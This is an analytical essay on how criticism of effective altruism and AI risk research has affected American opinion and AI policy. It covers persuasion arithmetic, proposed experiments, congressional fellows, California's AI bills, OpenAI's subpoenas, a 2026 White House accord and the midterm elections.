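Suppose a million different American adults watch a video attacking AI risk research, and it changes the minds of 2 per cent of them. That is 20,000 people. The country has about 260 million adults, so national opinion moves by

20,000 ÷ 260,000,000 ≈ 0.008 per cent,

which is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The margin of error in the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC was 2.9 points, more than 350 times as large. The next table varies the assumptions. None of the figures are measurements, and where there are several videos, it assumes that they have no viewers in common.

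| Adult American viewers | Share persuaded | People persuaded | Change in national opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 20,000 | 0.008 |
| 1 million | 10% | 100,000 | 0.04 |
| 10 million | 2% | 200,000 | 0.08 |
| 50 million | 5% | 2.5 million | 0.96 |
| 130 million | 2% | 2.6 million | 1.0 |

Even these figures overstate the videos' effect on American opinion. A video has fewer American viewers than views, because some people watch twice and many viewers of an English-language science channel live outside the United States. Some viewers leave after ten seconds, and some of those who change their minds will change them back.

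The same arithmetic applies to the safety groups. The Frame Fellowship's first round got an estimated 7 million views. If each view had come from a different American adult and 2 per cent of them had changed their minds, opinion would have moved by about 0.05 percentage points. Neither camp's videos could plausibly have produced majorities of 64 or 73 per cent by persuading viewers one at a time.

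A large effect would need repetition or influential viewers. Someone who hears the same complaint from a YouTuber, a podcast and a friend may be persuaded the third time, and no study of a single video would detect that. Alternatively, a few of the 20,000 may be journalists, grant-makers or congressional aides, who can pass a criticism on to millions or act on it themselves. Rethink Priorities found that awareness of effective altruism was two to three times as high among men as among women, and higher among richer people and those who had attended certain elite universities. Journalists, donors and officials often come from the same groups, so the movement's reputation could suffer among them while the national figures stay the same.

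### An experiment that could measure it

None of these polls and experiments isolates the effect of a video by Hossenfelder, Thorn, Brown or any other critic. National concern about AI has stayed high through several years of criticism, but it might have risen further without the critics. Comparing Hossenfelder's viewers with other people wouldn't help much, since those who choose her videos may already have been more sceptical.

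Random assignment would solve that problem. Researchers could ask a large group of adults how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, where they rank AI among national problems, whether they support safety standards and what they think of effective altruists. A third of the group would watch Hossenfelder's video on longtermism, and another third would watch one of her physics videos of the same length, so that any difference between these two groups came from the argument and not from her manner. The rest would watch the longtermism video followed by a reply from the movement, which would show whether answering critics does any good. Everyone would answer the questions again the same day and a month later. As a check on their answers, they would also divide a small payment among a malaria charity, an AI safety group and themselves.

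The study would have to be big. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 52 per cent, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, researchers need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800

people in each group, or nearly 30,000 in all. For a shift of five points, about 1,600 in each group would be enough, and the answers people gave beforehand would reduce both numbers somewhat.

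A second experiment could test credibility by showing everyone the same warning about AI and changing only the caption. The caption would name no sponsor for some viewers, and a safety group, an AI company or a university for others. The researchers could also describe the speaker as an effective altruist to half of each group. If that label made no difference but the AI company's name did, critics who want to discredit a warning would learn that mentioning effective altruism is less useful than mentioning a company sponsor.

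Paid participants watch videos to the end, but real viewers often don't. YouTube could avoid this problem by removing a video from the recommendations of a random subset of the people who would have seen it there, then surveying both that subset and the rest. The comparison would include people who skipped the video, left halfway through or went on to watch five more like it.

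## What the criticism has done to policy and to safety research

A criticism that barely changes national opinion can still matter if a governor or a president acts on it. People in power have repeated several of the criticisms of effective altruism and AI risk research, sometimes just before making a decision that the critics wanted. They nearly always had other reasons for the decision, and hardly anyone has published the drafts or memos that would show which reason mattered most.

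### Advisers in Washington and London

Bordelon's Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), revealed that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that a network preoccupied with long-term risks would divert Congress from rules that would restrain companies sooner. Fortune (2023) described the network's influence as covert.

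The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* explains that Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year posts at places such as Senate offices, the Department of Defense and RAND. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and was short of people with that knowledge.

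Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, thought it improper for Horizon fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* also reports Horizon's defence that it doesn't pursue particular policies or screen applicants for ideology. But a fellowship may not need to screen for beliefs if most applicants already hold them. Stretton went too far in saying that the AI industry had inserted staff into Congress. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, but it is a foundation, and its spokesman Mike Levine said many of its grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections.

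The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued more precisely that licences would entrench existing monopolies, according to The New American, a right-wing magazine. Levine replied that Open Philanthropy had no say in how Horizon chose, trained or placed its fellows, which doesn't address her argument.

A month before the Politico story, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for advanced AI, but Congress never passed their plan. The story may have made licences look suspect, but Congress seldom passes any technology law quickly. Horizon kept operating, and according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the institute to donors, every fellow who has completed the programme has stayed in policy or public service.

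The effective altruism label also did not stop Christiano's appointment to a government post. In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat, citing unnamed sources, reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology were threatening to resign over his expected arrival because of his links to effective altruism. A month later the commerce secretary named him head of AI safety at the government's new AI Safety Institute.

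The British government's position changed within months. Its white paper of March 2023 described existential risk from AI as "high impact, low probability". By September the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced an international safety summit and committed £100 million to an AI taskforce led by the investor Ian Hogarth, who had warned in the *Financial Times* about "God-like AI". Three of four partner organisations that the taskforce announced that month had received money from effective altruist donors. One was the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, and another was the evaluation team that later became METR.

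Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, called the new emphasis "a really dangerous distraction". Some of the sharpest complaints came from people who also feared extinction. Kemp, who had told Torres that MacAskill was wrong about warming, said researchers so closely tied to the bodies they wanted to regulate couldn't be trusted to do it fairly. Miotti, who now runs ControlAI, said closeness to the AI companies had made this branch of the movement "very subservient" to them.

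The American vice president, Kamala Harris, made a version of Aitken's argument in a London speech on the summit's first day. She asked whether the threat isn't existential for an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. The summit still focused on the most advanced models, though its declaration also mentioned bias and privacy. The taskforce became Britain's AI Safety Institute.

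Critics who credit donors with the British government's change of position also infer that the donations caused it because they came first. Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, pointed out that groups like his had petitioned the government for years, and he wasn't sure they had got any better at it. But by 2023 millions of people were using ChatGPT, and leading researchers, including Hinton, had begun to give public warnings.

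### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Wiener, then a state senator, proposed SB 1047, a bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue violators. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. Opponents in the technology industry called the bill the work of effective altruists and "doomers". They also pointed out that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that might profit from safety testing, and he gave up his stake.

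The politicians who opposed the bill mostly used the distraction argument rather than the label. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, wrote to Wiener that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. That September, Governor Gavin Newsom also distinguished "demonstrable" from "hypothetical" risks when discussing the bill, which he vetoed on the 29th.

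Newsom's veto message didn't mention effective altruism. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, even though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi had all opposed the bill, and much of California's tax revenue comes from technology companies and their staff. Newsom's stated objections, this opposition or the state's reliance on that revenue could each explain the veto, even if the movement's critics had no influence on it.

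Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener about catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. SB 53 probably succeeded because it demanded much less of the companies than the first bill did. The first bill's connections to effective altruism are unlikely to have been the decisive objection, since the same people were behind much of SB 53.

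### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from converting into a more conventional company. OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company, including the Future of Life Institute, Johnston's Midas Project and Encode, a youth-led group that had co-sponsored SB 1047. The lawyers wanted to know who funded these groups and whether Musk was behind them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy had brought the papers to his home during dinner, and that OpenAI had asked for his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees.

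OpenAI used the suspicion about billionaires to justify subpoenas that made small organisations hire lawyers. Kwon defended the subpoenas by saying that several groups had joined the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring at about the same time, and that Encode had supported Musk's side in court. A company may reasonably ask whether a competitor is paying for its critics, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But Encode and the Midas Project denied taking his money, and Calvin's messages about a state bill had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

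The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, which Newsom signed less than two weeks before Calvin made his subpoena public, but they may have discouraged other critics. That month, Zeff found that many non-profit leaders would discuss the matter only anonymously because they feared retaliation. It is hard to say how much of that fear came from OpenAI and how much from Sacks, who was attacking some of the same people in the same week.

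### The White House in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 President Trump took up a simplified version of Sacks's argument. *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that he did so after Amodei asked for an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and international guardrails. Trump answered that the only guardrail needed was a president with a high IQ. He also called himself the "Hoax Buster" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). On 24 September, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by the president's allies to make Amodei the face of warnings about AI.

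Five days later Amodei signed a pact with Trump, as did OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page accord, which Trump called "morally binding", calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

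The accord only partly fits the critics' case. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, which is what Sacks wanted. But a president who really thought the danger was a hoax would have little reason to want auditors. In October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting. It commissioned a report on the risks AI poses in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Hashim and Irwin, and told one official to set up a system for reporting incidents. The summer's break-ins are the most likely reason for this interest in control.

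The administration also disliked regulation before it had the argument it now uses to justify that position. In the summer of 2025, months before Sacks wrote about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", Trump's tax and spending bill contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Officials who want to beat China and hear constantly from rich companies have reason to oppose new rules without a theory about effective altruists. The theory may still have helped them dismiss Amodei when he asked for them.

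The Foundation for Freedom Online gave a more elaborate justification on 21 September, eight days before the accord. Its report describes AI safety as a self-reinforcing system in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors subsidise journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. The report likens this to policing disinformation, largely on the basis of Aviv Ovadya's career. In 2021 Ovadya suggested to Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to simply restoring or banning Trump's account, such as delaying his posts for seven days or requiring readers to answer comprehension questions before seeing posts that broke the rules. Two years later Ovadya advised an OpenAI programme that offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave.

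Ovadya connects the two fields, and people who decide what a chatbot may say about an election have political power. But the OpenAI programme was about public participation, not extinction. Testing whether a model can break into a computer also differs from judging whether a post is misinformation, because another laboratory can repeat the test and see whether the computer was safe.

The comparison could still do harm, because Republicans had acted on the earlier accusation. Republican-led committees in Congress subpoenaed disinformation researchers, activists sued some of those researchers, and in 2024 Stanford wound down much of its Internet Observatory. Nothing in the accord suggests that the foundation persuaded the White House to treat evaluators the same way. The accord calls for more outside evaluation, though the companies can still choose how much.

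### Republicans and the midterms

The ban on state AI laws failed because many Republicans opposed it. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, protested that it would undo a law she had just helped pass to protect children, according to Transformer. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders to defend their states' powers. Senator Ted Cruz negotiated a compromise five-year ban, but the deal collapsed after Bannon and others objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

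Most of these Republicans were not worried about extinction, so the vote is poor evidence that they had accepted the case for AI risk research. It does show that many of them would defy both the White House and the technology companies. Some also object to superintelligence for reasons unrelated to the arguments made at Oxford. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's programme, considers it blasphemous to build something greater than the human mind. He has written a book against transhumanism, which Torres also opposes, and he shares Yudkowsky's opposition to building superintelligence.

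The attack on "doomers" had money behind it in the elections of November 2026, and it did badly. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the safety campaign groups "won big" while the industry's did poorly. The industry group Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it had entered, in South Carolina. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts eleven candidates whom two safety groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, had tried to defeat, all of whom lost.

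That record is less impressive than it looks, because Democrats won almost everywhere. If each of the eleven already had a 90% chance of losing, and the races were independent, all eleven would have lost about 30% of the time even with no spending against them. Results in a national landslide are correlated, which makes it even more likely that all eleven would lose. Campaign groups also tend to choose opponents who can be beaten.

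Hashim, who thinks strong AI laws are now much more likely, accepts that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, are just as cautious, though they write for the Center for AI Safety and had an interest in claiming a larger effect. They cite a poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more voters said the same about other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

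Voters who did care about AI often cared about data centres. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres helped the Democrats. The results show that a politician could support AI regulation, and take money from groups that Sacks's allies despise, without obvious punishment. They don't show that the public rejected the critics' view of AI risk research, because a voter who dislikes a nearby data centre may never have heard of alignment.

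Some Republicans drew that conclusion themselves. Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, wrote two days after the vote that the party had lost ground on AI safety. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026) advises the party to win the issue back by 2028 by writing the September accord into law.

### Money on both sides

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group in Washington, says that money on both sides has polarised policymakers. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that large amounts of safety money were going into the races by mid-October. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million up to 6 November. Groups close to the industry spent $27.9 million of that, and safety groups and their populist allies spent $44.4 million. The critics' picture of a rich safety lobby was therefore more accurate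 in 2026 than it had been when Leading the Future had more money to spend than the safety groups.

A super PAC gives politicians a reason to take a side early and to distrust anyone the other side pays. A legislator who might have accepted a technical briefing from a Horizon fellow in 2023 may now see that fellow as a donor's agent. But the money may also have followed an existing division, since donors spend where they expect a fight. The 99 to 1 vote came before most of the spending, which fits Hickok's view, but one vote on an unpopular ban is weak evidence of how much politicians agreed beforehand.

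garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, argues that partisan support does little harm to an issue that is already popular. Its examples include Trump's retreat on tariffs under heavy Democratic criticism. When Sanders came out against a company's surveillance cameras, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed. These are chosen cases, and Cohen's experiments with party labels point the other way. Voters may treat AI differently because they already have an opinion of it. Their representatives, who need donors and party leaders, are likelier to behave as Hickok describes.

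### Changing names

Many people who work on AI risk have stopped calling themselves effective altruists, or never did. In 2023 Krueger described himself as "EA-adjacent", and a British government spokesperson said an adviser who had spoken at an effective altruism conference was "not part of the core" of the movement. In March 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *WIRED* that she didn't identify with effective altruism and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Her husband, Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell, led Open Philanthropy and had recently joined Anthropic.

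Both critics and events had made it damaging to be called an effective altruist. The FTX fraud came first, and then in November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Much of the press blamed the dismissal on board members with ties to the movement. Sacks's attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" came eight months after the *WIRED* interview, so it can't explain what Amodei said there. Open Philanthropy gave an unrelated reason for renaming itself Coefficient Giving, saying it now wanted to help many donors rather than mainly one couple. A person may also simply disagree with a movement that friends and relatives belong to. Still, denying a connection that reporters can easily find makes a company look evasive and gives writers such as Goertzel something to uncover.

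In February 2025 the British government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on dangers such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. Anyone who hoped that ridiculing the risk of extinction would make room for AI ethics got nearly the opposite. Ministers didn't mention effective altruism. They were eager for economic growth and for good relations with the United States, whose new vice president, JD Vance, had just told a summit in Paris that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. In June the American government removed "safety" from its own institute's name as well.

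### Recruits and neighbours

There is little sign that criticism has left the field short of people. The Frame Fellowship turned away most of its applicants, and Horizon's fellows seem to stay in policy. But more people might have applied without the criticism, and rapid progress in AI gives people a strong reason to join whatever the press says about the movement. The criticism may also have put off people with knowledge the field lacks, such as social scientists or trade unionists. A safety group could cheaply measure some of this by advertising the same job in two versions, only one of which mentions effective altruism.

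The criticism seems most likely to have done lasting damage to cooperation with AI ethics, though here too the quarrel over funding and priorities is partly about real differences. AlgorithmWatch (2025), a group that works on the harms and benefits of AI now in use, says it takes long-term risks seriously and wants evidence to guide efforts to do good, and it recognises these as ideas of longtermism and effective altruism. But it keeps its distance from both movements because it finds gaps in how they treat social and political questions and thinks they receive "outsized resources" for suiting Silicon Valley's ambitions.

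A safety group that wanted AlgorithmWatch as an ally would therefore gain little by defending longtermism, and might gain more by sharing money or supporting rules on bias. AI safety and AI ethics have had common opponents since at least the summer of 2025, when unions, Sanders, religious conservatives and safety groups all fought the ban on state AI laws. Gage's guide still lists the two as separate factions, and says that only AI safety spent substantial money in the midterms.
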